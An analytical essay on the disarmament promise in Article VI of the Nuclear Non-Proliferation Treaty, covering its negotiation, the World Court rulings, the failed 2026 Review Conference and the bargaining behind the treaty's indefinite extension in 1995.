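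Ford, the former American envoy who defended the unequal rules, argued for a narrow reading in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). He observed that the treaty flatly commits the non-nuclear-weapon states not to make nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, so the drafters could have written an equally firm duty for the five nuclear powers to disarm if they had meant to impose one. He also relied on the preamble, in which the parties hope to ease international tension "in order to facilitate" the elimination of nuclear arsenals, and expect that elimination to come under the treaty on general disarmament. He concluded that the five need not give up all their nuclear weapons before the rest of the world gives up its conventional ones, and that other governments share the job of making disarmament possible.

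*Remarks of John Burroughs* (Burroughs, 2026), a talk by an analyst at an American disarmament group, rejected the link between nuclear and general disarmament. States banned biological and chemical weapons by separate treaties without waiting for general disarmament. Article VI's wording supports Burroughs, since listing nuclear disarmament separately would have little point if it could only come as part of general disarmament. Russia nonetheless told the 2026 Review Conference that nuclear disarmament must be "seamlessly integrated" into general disarmament. Nobody expects general disarmament soon, so Russia's reading would delay nuclear disarmament indefinitely.

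### How the sentence came about

The original idea, in a UN resolution that Ireland sponsored in 1961, was that nuclear-armed states would agree not to pass on their weapons and other states would agree not to acquire any. The non-aligned countries wanted more. In September 1965, the eight that sat on the Eighteen-Nation Committee, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, asked that the treaty be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and reduce stockpiles. Their draft resolution led to General Assembly resolution 2028 that November, which no state opposed. It called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and described the treaty as a step towards disarmament.

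Diplomats have cited the word "balance" ever since, but the resolution did not define it. Ford stresses that the eight non-aligned members wrote "or followed by", which allowed disarmament to come later and outside the treaty. India and Egypt pushed for the treaty itself to require arms cuts, but most of the others did not back them.

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts with no disarmament article. The wording of Article VI began with a Mexican proposal the next month, which named several goals for the negotiations. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015), a study of the Geneva records, quotes the Mexican ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, calling it an "imperfect obligation". Castañeda also thought that insisting on specific measures would amount to opposing any treaty. The superpowers' next draft, in January 1968, kept his phrase about good faith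 but dropped the specific goals. Alva Myrdal of Sweden conceded that states could hardly bind themselves in law to reach agreements. Her delegation then worked to tighten the text, and its amendments added the words "at an early date".

This history supports Ford on an important point, because several governments asked for specific disarmament steps in the treaty and did not get them. But it also shows that the superpowers added the article to win signatures. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the committee that the treaty would not last without some progress on disarmament. Harries concludes that governments expected disarmament to follow, but valued non-proliferation too much to make it conditional on disarmament. The lawyer Daniel Joyner treats the treaty as a contract in which each side made its promise in exchange for the other's. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association agreed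 that disarmament and peaceful technology entered the text only once non-nuclear states joined the talks, but accused Joyner of being selective with his facts.

Rich countries complained of inequality too. Franz Josef Strauss, a West German minister, called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Walt Rostow, President Johnson's security adviser, admitted to the Soviet ambassador that it was hard to get countries to sign up for "third-class nuclear status". American protection made the unequal terms easier for West Germany, Italy and Japan to accept, but India and Egypt had no such protection.

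### The World Court's opinion

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. In its July 1996 *Advisory Opinion on the Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the court split seven to seven on the central issue. But the judges, including those from all five nuclear-weapon states, unanimously found that states have an obligation to pursue "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament, which the Assembly had not asked about. The court said that Article VI requires "a precise result" as well as certain conduct.

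The difference matters because someone who promises only to look for a buyer keeps the promise even if nobody buys. Ford answered that advisory opinions are not binding, and that the judges' comments on Article VI carried little weight because nobody had asked for them. His better objection is that an agreement needs at least two parties, so a state that negotiated in good faith would be in breach whenever its rival refused to sign.

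Burroughs grants that a duty to negotiate does not normally include a duty to agree. He thinks Article VI is an exception because eliminating nuclear weapons is the treaty's stated goal, and he suspects that fear of nuclear war influenced the judges. He also points out that the judges relied on decades of unanimous UN resolutions as well as the treaty, and infers that the duty binds India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea too.

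Ford's objection works well against blaming a single state for the lack of an agreement. It is a much weaker defence of the five together, who control nearly all the weapons and could agree among themselves to reduce them. He allows that the parties might be in breach collectively. His own reading is also stricter than it first looks, because it requires each state to seek negotiations sincerely. But he adds that even a complete absence of talks would not prove that any particular state was at fault. The court's reading would not settle many cases either, since a state that must disarm eventually can claim in any given year that it is working towards it.

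### The Marshall Islands in court

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had accepted the court's authority in advance. According to the ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017), the Marshall Islands wanted the court to declare that the states had broken the promise and order them to comply within a year.

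The court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016 without considering whether the defendants had broken any duty. It can only decide a dispute that already exists, and the lawsuit itself could not create one. The majority held that a dispute requires the defendant to have known, or to have been unable to avoid knowing, that the other side opposed its position. The International Court of Justice's press release on the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), explains why the evidence fell short. In 2013 the islands' foreign minister had urged nuclear states to intensify their efforts, which the majority took as encouragement rather than an accusation. In February 2014 their representative accused states with arsenals of failing in their legal duties, but did so at a conference in Mexico that Britain did not attend, and did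 not mention British conduct.

The judges in the British case split eight to eight, and the president, Ronny Abraham, broke the tie. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), Abraham said he had doubted the recent rulings behind the awareness requirement but felt bound by them. Vice-President Yusuf dissented. He called the requirement new and found that a dispute had been forming before the case began.

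The eight judges who sided with Britain came from six nuclear-armed states (Britain, France, the United States, Russia, China and India) and two American allies (Italy and Japan). The other eight came from Somalia, Slovakia, Morocco, Brazil, Uganda, Jamaica, Australia and Algeria. The split is weak evidence of bias, because judges do not represent their governments and judges from five of those six nuclear-armed states had supported the unanimous finding of 1996. But it probably did little to build confidence in the court among states that already thought the system favoured the powerful.

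The ruling seemed to allow another suit against Britain if a formal complaint was sent first. But in 2017 Britain excluded cases about nuclear disarmament from its acceptance of the court's authority unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also consented and took part. No court has decided whether a state broke Article VI.

### The promises of 2000 and 2010

Article VI lists no steps, so governments tried to agree on some at Review Conferences. In 2000 all the parties accepted thirteen practical steps. In one, the five nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The others included a test ban, a halt to producing bomb material, two rounds of American and Russian strategic cuts (START II and START III), and the preservation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

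Much of this collapsed quickly. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, START II never took effect and negotiations on START III never began. Instead, the United States and Russia agreed in 2002 to make a large cut in their deployed strategic warheads, to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by 2012. The agreement had no inspection system of its own.

Ford argues that the thirteen steps were a political statement, not law. The conference put them in a report, called them practical, and did not claim to be interpreting the treaty. He is probably right about their legal form. He also accepts that carrying them out would be evidence of good faith, but denies that failing to do so would prove a breach. That second point is fair if a government finds another way to disarm. If it drops a step without replacing it, others have some reason to doubt its good faith.

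The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states promised to work on cutting all types of nuclear weapons, to reduce the weapons' role in their military doctrines, and to report back in 2014. They reported, and New START, which the American and Russian presidents had signed weeks before the conference, led to cuts, but no further negotiated cuts followed. Britain planned in 2010 to shrink its stockpile to 180 warheads, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 and stopped publishing its numbers. Elbahtimy (2026) recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that delegates broke into applause when the 2010 plan passed. No Review Conference has agreed on a substantive outcome since.

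### The record in warheads

The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose for most of two decades after the treaty opened for signature, so the arms race did not end "at an early date". The total has since fallen by more than four-fifths, from more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026).

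The table gives estimates from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. A stockpile here means warheads that armed forces could use, and the last column also includes those awaiting dismantlement.

| | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | All warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
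| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **9,614** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, attribute this entirely to the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use grew by about 130 in a year. Russia accounts for 91 of these, partly because the researchers revised their earlier estimate, so the one-year rise should be treated with some caution. They think new warheads may soon outnumber dismantled ones.

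China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. It has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than either the United States or Russia, though far fewer warheads. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as each of the other two has now. China says that the countries with the largest arsenals should disarm first. That is a reasonable argument for China to make its cuts later, but it does not justify expanding in the meantime, because Article VI has no exemption for smaller arsenals.

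All five are also replacing their weapons. The United States is developing a new land-based missile, submarine and bomber. The missile is so late that the one it replaces will stay in service until at least 2050, eighty years after the NPT took effect. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule. President Macron announced in March 2026 that he had ordered more warheads for France and would no longer disclose the total. Britain plans to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. Kristensen and Korda judge that these programmes go well beyond maintenance. Some of the work does only maintain existing forces, and Article VI does not forbid a government to replace an old missile while it negotiates.

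New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, according to the Exchange Monitor. It did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and later offered to observe the limits for another year, but the United States did not take up the offer. The two countries now have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. The treaty's exchanges of data ended too, so outsiders will find it harder to know what either side has.

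### The defence

The nuclear powers reply that they have done a great deal and that worsening international conditions have kept them from doing more. Ford made the American case in 2007, when the record looked better. He said the United States had dismantled more than 13,000 nuclear weapons since 1988. It had stopped enriching uranium for bombs in 1964 and producing plutonium for them in 1988. It had also agreed to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium for use in reactors, and about a tenth of American electricity was coming from former Soviet weapons material.

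Critics said that these cuts merely adjusted the arsenals to the end of the Cold War. Ford answered that this fits the preamble, in which easing tension is the way to make disarmament possible. He is right that dismantling a warhead because nobody needs it any more still counts as disarmament. But by the same argument, governments have a reason to stop disarming when tension returns. Ford later argued in the New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Wisdom for a New Disarmament Discourse* that some American disarmament policies had suited the years after the Cold War and needed adjustment.

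*The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) reports the Non-Aligned Movement's reply that when other states gave up the bomb, they did not agree that the great powers could wait to disarm until they felt secure. The text supports this, because Article VI does not make negotiations wait for better security conditions. The five nuclear powers also create much of the insecurity they cite. Russia invaded Ukraine, China filled new silos with missiles, and the United States is planning a missile shield that could push its rivals to build more weapons. Each can reasonably point to what the others have done, but bad conditions excuse a failure to reach agreement more easily than a refusal to negotiate.

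### The 2026 Review Conference

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks, ending on 22 May 2026. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, circulated an early draft and cut it from 13 pages to 8 in search of consensus. The last version still had one paragraph in brackets, which meant delegations had not agreed on it. It included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on a passage faulting Iran, according to Flatoff and Kimball. Iran rejected it, and also objected to the removal of an earlier draft's condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet decided not to put the document to the conference, so no state had to block it in public.

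The Iran dispute drew attention away from changes to the disarmament section. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, though they were quarrelling about almost everything else. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) found that they had removed any promise to begin "negotiations on disarmament", or even to hold discussions urgently. The final draft asked them for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control. It also omitted earlier references to a successor to New START and to pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. According to Rauf's comparison of the drafts, the conference would no longer have reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, only "recalled" them.

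The non-nuclear-weapon states had hoped for more progress on accountability. Under earlier drafts, the five nuclear-weapon states would have presented reports on their arsenals in every review cycle and discussed them with other governments in open session. The last draft limited this to the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary". Elbahtimy, who was there on the final day, thought the weaker wording had left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether the text passed.

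This was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and that dispute and the later ones over Ukraine and Iran had little to do with warhead numbers. Chatham House notes that the 1985 conference reached consensus when arsenals were close to their peak, because Washington and Moscow had decided to cooperate. Whether a conference reaches consensus is therefore poor evidence of whether the nuclear powers have kept their promise. The deletions are better evidence, because they show what the five were unwilling to promise even in a document with little legal force.

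The American delegation said the NPT was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Canada, an American ally, asked the nuclear-weapon states to "honour their word".

### What critics can prove

In 1967, British diplomats' talking points for promoting the treaty to West Germany described the regular reviews as a chance to "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear states. Myrdal asked what would happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden wanted a lack of disarmament to be explicit grounds for leaving the treaty, but the superpowers did not agree. Harries notes that dissatisfied states can do little at a conference except refuse to approve a final document. This threat is weak if the nuclear powers don't need one.

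Ford argues that if the United States is in breach of Article VI, so are most other parties, because they too owe good-faith negotiations and few are conducting any, least of all on general disarmament. He says they also have a duty to help prevent new arms races, which he thinks includes being firm with Iran. But many non-nuclear states negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, while all five nuclear-weapon states stayed away. Although the five had reasons to dislike the ban, this record makes it hard for them to claim that the others have neglected Article VI as much as they have.

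The best-supported accusation in 2026 is that the five are not negotiating, which is a narrower charge than that they promised to disarm and did not. Kimball writes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying, and his colleague Flatoff told the ban treaty's members much the same in the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026). The accusation holds even on Ford's reading, which requires governments to seek talks in earnest. It is harder to make against any one of them. The United States says it has proposed talks among all five. China's representative replied that his country had "no interest" in them, and called them an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. (Russia has slightly more warheads than the United States.) China and Russia both say that Washington let New START lapse.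 Each can present itself as the willing partner, and nobody has the authority to decide between them.

Governments may have accepted Article VI's promise partly because it is vague. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, observes that elites in Washington and Delhi have found it easy to endorse lofty calls for disarmament because they expected little practical effect.

If Article VI is read narrowly, the five nuclear powers promised less, so it is harder to accuse them of hypocrisy. But that reading also makes the original deal look more unequal, which is a problem for those who defend them.

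MIRI's draft ban on superintelligence is more precise than Article VI, because inspectors could in principle tell when someone had crossed its numerical limits. If the leading AI countries instead offered to negotiate in good faith about sharing the technology's benefits, latecomers would have as much trouble proving a breach as the Marshall Islands did.

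## The 1995 extension of the treaty and its unmet promises

The NPT was originally temporary, and in 1995 its members had to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear powers badly wanted the support of the states without nuclear weapons for making it permanent. The members agreed to do so, and the nuclear powers made promises about nuclear tests, bomb material, the Middle East and future reviews. Critics think the non-nuclear states gave up their only bargaining power for very little. Others think these states had little bargaining power to begin with, because nearly all of them wanted the treaty to last.

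### Why the treaty had a time limit

In *Networked Nonproliferation*, the political scientist Onderco traces the treaty's time limit to America's European allies. The United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed a treaty without an end date. West German officials feared that a permanent treaty would prevent their industry from keeping up with modern technology, and an Italian delegate compared it to an "iron corset" that future generations might burst. Switzerland wrote in 1967 that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their arms.

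Italy proposed a treaty that would renew itself at regular intervals unless a state gave six months' notice that it was leaving. The Soviet Union would not accept such an easy exit, and the superpowers settled on a 25-year term, roughly as long as nuclear technology had existed. Tanzania complained that even that term would leave developing countries in "comparative technological backwardness".

Article X required the parties to meet after those 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for a succession of fixed periods. They could not vote to end it at once, but they could have chosen an extension so short that it would soon expire. Rust, an American arms control official, told ADST, which records the memories of American diplomats, that the parties could have extended the treaty by a day if it had been a bust.

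Extending the treaty by successive periods could work in two ways. Under the version diplomats called "red light", the treaty would renew automatically every 25 years unless a majority voted to stop it. Under the "green light" version, it would lapse unless a majority voted to continue it. The second would have given critics far more power, because the nuclear powers would have had to win a new majority each time.

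The non-nuclear states had leverage in the vote because any decision needed a majority of all the parties, including those that did not attend. The treaty had 178 parties by then, so a proposal needed 90 votes, and the non-aligned group had over a hundred members. Thomas Graham, who ran the American campaign for extension, later wrote that no option could have prevailed against the group's coordinated opposition.

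### The American campaign

By 1995 the European allies had dropped their objections. They had American protection, and few of them still wanted to keep a nuclear option open. Washington's main worry was now the Non-Aligned Movement.

*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how the United States sought votes. Only 84 of the 140 parties had attended the previous Review Conference, in 1990. American officials thought most of the absentees would support them if they came, so they proposed moving the meeting from Geneva to New York, where more small countries have diplomats. They also encouraged Pacific microstates to join the treaty in time to vote, and the US Department of Energy paid for a representative of Palau to fly in. In the end, 175 states took part.

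Some of the persuasion was more forceful. President Clinton sent what the New York Times called "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico. Just before the conference, his secretary of state mentioned that an American aid package had recently saved Mexico's economy from collapse. Venezuela's ambassador resigned in the last week of the conference when his government dropped its opposition, a change he blamed on outside pressure. Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador who gathered support for the American position, said soon afterwards that "of course pressure was applied", but denied that it explained the outcome.

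The nuclear powers also made concessions. At every Review Conference, the non-aligned states had demanded a ban on nuclear tests, and Clinton now backed one. The United States dropped its demand for a right to leave the ban after ten years, and Britain and France stopped asking for permission to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April, six days before the conference opened, the UN Security Council passed a resolution offering NPT members without nuclear weapons some assurance of help against a nuclear attack, though not the binding guarantee that many of them wanted.

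Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan ambassador who presided over the conference, thought the nuclear powers offered little else. In his memoir, *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2023), he writes that they had adopted a "lowest cost strategy". They made no significant move on access to peaceful nuclear technology and ignored modest requests for money for nuclear medicine and agriculture.

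In *Extending the NPT?*, Onderco and Nuti (2020) brought former negotiators together to compare memories and documents. They found that Western governments had spent their preparation almost entirely on counting votes and splitting the non-aligned states. These governments knew they would have to offer something in return for making the treaty permanent, but had not worked out what.

### The non-aligned states divide

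The opponents of a permanent extension could not agree on an alternative. Indonesia, Iran, Myanmar, Thailand and Papua New Guinea wanted rolling extensions, Nigeria wanted a single fixed period, and Venezuela wanted another extension conference later. Mexico first asked for disarmament commitments alongside whatever extension the parties chose, and eventually accepted an indefinite one.

They did agree that the ballot should be secret, to protect small states from reprisals. The Western and Eastern European groups wanted an open vote. The parties argued about this before and throughout the conference and never settled it.

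South Africa did most to break the deadlock. It had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons and had joined the Non-Aligned Movement only in 1994. Its diplomats favoured a green-light extension. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026) describes a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April at which du Preez and his colleague Peter Goosen briefed Thabo Mbeki, then deputy president. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, wanted a limited extension. Mbeki overruled him, saying that the treaty was too important to put at risk and that freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation was like a basic human right. He wanted South Africa to support indefinite extension together with a set of principles that would carry moral weight, which Goosen and du Preez had to draft overnight.

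Accounts still differ on why Mbeki decided this. Onderco says the South African and American governments began cooperating closely with a meeting between Mbeki and Vice President Gore in late February. Clinton and Colin Powell, who had recently retired as America's top general, had written to Nelson Mandela asking for his support. Craig and colleagues add that South Africa badly needed foreign investment. But Du Preez says that neither he nor the officials he asked in both countries found any sign that American pressure had influenced the decision.

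His account is good evidence that Washington made no crude threat, but a foreign ministry official might not have known everything that influenced Mbeki. South Africa had given up its own bomb, so it also had an obvious reason to want its neighbours permanently bound by the treaty. A South African delegate asked how a government can avoid appearing to cave in if its own interests lead it to the position Washington wants.

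Nzo announced the new policy in New York on 19 April. He called the principles a "yardstick" for judging whether states kept their word, and proposed a stronger review system. The following week, non-aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia. South Africa and Benin argued for indefinite extension, and the ministers did not agree on a common position. Each non-aligned government could now decide for itself, which made the American and Canadian lobbying much easier.

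### Dhanapala's package

Dhanapala had preferred automatic 25-year extensions, but after talking to every delegation that had not declared its view, he concluded that a majority wanted to make the treaty permanent. He thought winning a divisive vote would damage the treaty by showing how many members lacked confidence in it. He therefore looked for promises that would persuade the minority not to insist on a vote.

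Dhanapala negotiated them in a group of about 25 states, starting from a South African draft. The group included the five nuclear powers and critics such as Mexico, Indonesia and Iran. Most states had no direct part in the drafting, though the regional groups could comment through their coordinators. He left out even Argentina and Finland, to keep the meetings small enough to be useful.

On 5 May the conference received three rival proposals. Canada's proposal, for indefinite extension without conditions, had 104 sponsors, including Canada. Mexico's proposal combined indefinite extension with calls for action on disarmament. Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states proposed extending the treaty for 25-year periods that would renew automatically unless a majority objected.

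Canada's proposal was less certain to win a vote than it looks. Du Preez recalls that many non-aligned delegates signed the Canadian list without instructions from home, and he thinks most non-aligned states would have preferred one of the 25-year options. Two campaign groups that surveyed delegations' speeches counted only 63 to 73 firm supporters of unconditional extension. Dhanapala believed the majority was real, but he also thought the Mexican text attracted many of Canada's sponsors. In a secret ballot, fifteen defections would have left Canada short of the 90 votes it needed. An open vote would have been much safer for Canada, since few governments would have wanted to sponsor a proposal and then publicly vote against it.

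Dhanapala avoided the test with wording that a government could let pass without saying that it agreed. An early draft of the extension decision said that the conference had decided "by consensus" that a majority favoured permanence. Some states objected because they accepted that the majority existed but did not belong to it, so he removed "by consensus". The final text stated only that, as a majority existed for indefinite extension, the treaty would continue in force indefinitely.

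### Egypt's price

Supporters of the extension still had to satisfy the Arab states. Egypt had told the United States in 1994 that it would not support even a long extension unless Israel took a concrete step towards joining the NPT. Talks with Israel produced no such step. On 9 May, fourteen Arab states proposed a resolution that criticised Israel's uninspected nuclear facilities and called on it to join without delay.

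The United States would not accept a text that named Israel alone. Negotiators considered also naming the region's other non-members (Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates), but could not agree on that either. They named no country and instead called on all Middle Eastern states that had not yet joined the treaty to do so. The Arab sponsors refused to put their names to the weaker text, so Dhanapala asked the United States, Britain and Russia to sponsor it. This was a modest victory for Egypt, because three nuclear powers had publicly backed the cause.

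Egypt had leverage because Dhanapala wanted to avoid a vote. Onderco and Nuti conclude that the treaty would have become permanent even without the resolution, but that Egypt could threaten to force a vote that everyone else wanted to avoid. In remarks published by the Global Security Institute, Dhanapala says that without the resolution the conference would not have reached the extension decision it did. The two accounts are compatible if he means a decision without a vote, as he puts it in his memoir.

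At the plenary meeting on 11 May 1995, described in IDN's *25 Years After the Indefinite Extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the conference adopted three decisions and the Middle East resolution without a vote. It then failed to agree on a final declaration reviewing the previous five years. Dhanapala mainly blames a lack of time, but Albin, whose study Tannenwald summarises, found that disputes over Article VI were the most important reason. The parties therefore made the treaty permanent while still disagreeing about whether the nuclear powers had complied with it.

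### What the package promised

The extension was legally binding, while Dhanapala described the other two decisions as "politically binding". The decision on principles and objectives contained a programme of action on disarmament, with a test ban, a treaty to stop making material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. The decision on reviews kept the five-yearly conferences and added preparatory sessions to discuss substance as well as procedure. In the Middle East resolution, the parties called for all states in the region to join the NPT and accept full inspection, and for practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

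| Promise | By when | What happened | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests | 1996 | The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 | Not in force, because nine necessary states have not ratified it |
| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | Start immediately, finish early | Negotiations never began | No treaty |
| Make determined efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals | No date | The United States and Russia made large cuts | Usable stockpiles are growing again |
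| Consider further steps to protect non-nuclear states from nuclear attack | No date | The five agreed on no binding global guarantee | Non-aligned states still ask for one |
| Work for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No date | Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates joined the NPT; Israel did not | No zone |
| Create more nuclear-weapon-free zones | Preferably by 2000 | Southeast Asian states signed a treaty in 1995 and African states in 1996 | Both treaties are in force |
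| Hold stronger reviews | From 1997 | Preparatory sessions now take up substance | The sessions continue, but the last three conferences agreed on no outcome |

The clearest successes were the two new zones, which the non-nuclear states largely created for themselves.

### The test ban

Governments met the only firm deadline in the package by finishing negotiations on the test ban treaty, which all five nuclear powers signed in September 1996. But they had not promised to bring it into force. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it, so any one of them can hold it up.

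Britain and France ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1998. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has never ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified. Egypt and Iran are non-nuclear-weapon states, so the nuclear powers are not solely to blame for the delay in the treaty's entry into force.

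The ban has still had an effect. China tested a bomb three days after the 1995 conference closed, and France began a new series of tests that September, although both had just accepted a call for "utmost restraint". Both stopped in 1996, and no nuclear-weapon state has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since. Craig and colleagues discount this concession because the main nuclear powers had enough test data by the mid-1990s to maintain their weapons for the foreseeable future, so a ban would restrain newcomers more. That is a fair point about who benefits more, but the established powers would also give up tests that help them develop new designs.

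The restraint on nuclear testing is now less secure. Kimball warns that President Trump has threatened to resume testing. Rauf reports that in 2026 the United States accused China of conducting very small secret tests, which China denied. Most members at the 2026 Review Conference wanted to defend the ban. In Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), Kimball counts the final draft's support for the test ban treaty as a success, achieved over American opposition. Rauf complains that a passage recognising a norm against testing disappeared from the same draft. Both may be right, since a draft can support the treaty without recognising an existing norm.

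### The fissile material treaty

Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. The parties wanted talks on banning its production to begin at once in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that now has 65 members and decides by consensus. More than thirty years later, the talks have not begun. The Conference agreed in 2009 on a programme of work that included them, but Pakistan then blocked its implementation.

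Pakistan objects that a ban covering only new production would be unfair, because the states with the largest stocks of fissile material would keep their lead. Pakistan has less material than India, and it complains that India's 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules could widen the gap. NPT members had already disagreed in 1995 about whether a treaty should cover existing stocks, which most of the nuclear powers wanted to leave out.

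Pakistan is not a party to the NPT and made no promises in 1995. The five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty could have negotiated a ban on producing fissile material for weapons among themselves elsewhere, but they never did. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they have already stopped production, so for them a ban would mostly confirm existing policy. China has made no such public commitment.

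### The Middle East zone

Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates had all joined the NPT by 1997, which left Israel as the only state in the region outside it. Israel had never agreed to the 1995 resolution. The resolution's three sponsors had promised to work for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which depended on Israel, and one of the sponsors, the United States, was Israel's closest ally.

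The 2010 Review Conference planned a regional meeting for 2012, and Finland agreed to host it. The United States announced in November 2012 that the meeting could not take place because of turmoil in the region and disagreement over the terms. Egypt walked out of an NPT preparatory session the following year in protest. In 2018 the UN General Assembly voted to hold a conference on the zone every year until the region's states agree on a treaty. The conference first met in 2019, but Israel and the United States have stayed away.

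Israel argues that regional peace and recognition must come before disarmament, while Egypt thinks Israel's arsenal is an obstacle to peace. Both positions have some merit. Iraq, Libya and Syria all ran secret nuclear programmes while members of the NPT, so Israel had some reason to doubt that the treaty guaranteed its safety. But the sponsors knew of this dispute when they offered the resolution, and the Arab states could reasonably expect more from them than three decades of statements. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran have made an agreement even less likely.

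### Stronger reviews

The new review process was supposed to replace some of the leverage the non-nuclear states had lost. Dhanapala hoped that clear benchmarks and more frequent meetings would embarrass governments that broke their promises. The benchmarks helped produce the disarmament commitments of 2000. They also gave critics a dated list of pledges, so nuclear-armed states could no longer claim that nobody had agreed on what disarmament required.

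But the reviews cannot penalize a state that falls short. The NPT has no secretariat of its own and no executive council to act between conferences. According to Rauf, the Netherlands proposed at the 2026 conference to cut the number of preparatory sessions before the next review from three to two. The proposal failed, though several European states, Argentina, Australia and Canada supported it. Its backers said that fewer sessions would be more efficient, but Rauf suspected that they wanted to reduce scrutiny of the nuclear powers and their allies.

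### Did the non-nuclear states give away their leverage?

Craig and colleagues call the 1995 package a face-saving exercise for supporters of disarmament, who gave up their only leverage for pledges that nobody could enforce. They attribute the result to American dominance after the Cold War, when non-aligned states could no longer play Washington off against Moscow. Miguel Marín Bosch, a Mexican ambassador who had long campaigned for disarmament, said that these states used to play in the stadium of the Cold War and were now "playing in Yankee Stadium".

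The timing of the concessions supports this view. The United States, Britain and France made concessions on the test ban when they needed votes, and the Security Council offered its assurances days before the conference. The nuclear powers have had no comparable deadline since. With 25-year extensions, they would have faced another in 2020, when the test ban treaty was still not in force and the fissile material talks had not begun.

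The deadline had limited value as leverage, though. For most of the time it was in place, from 1970 to 1995, the superpowers built more weapons. The threat to let the NPT lapse was also weak because carrying it out would have hurt the states that made it. Egypt, for example, would have lost a limit on Iran's and Iraq's nuclear ambitions without gaining any control over Israel's. Graham had argued in 1989 that the treaty would remain in force if the parties failed to agree. If other governments accepted this, those that held out would gain nothing and annoy Washington.

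The opposite reading is that most members got what they wanted. Dhanapala found overwhelming support for some kind of extension. Only three states opposed an indefinite extension outright in their opening speeches, although others proposed alternatives. Permanence meant that a government no longer had to wonder whether its neighbours would be free to build a bomb in 25 years' time. That benefit did not depend on the nuclear powers keeping any promise.

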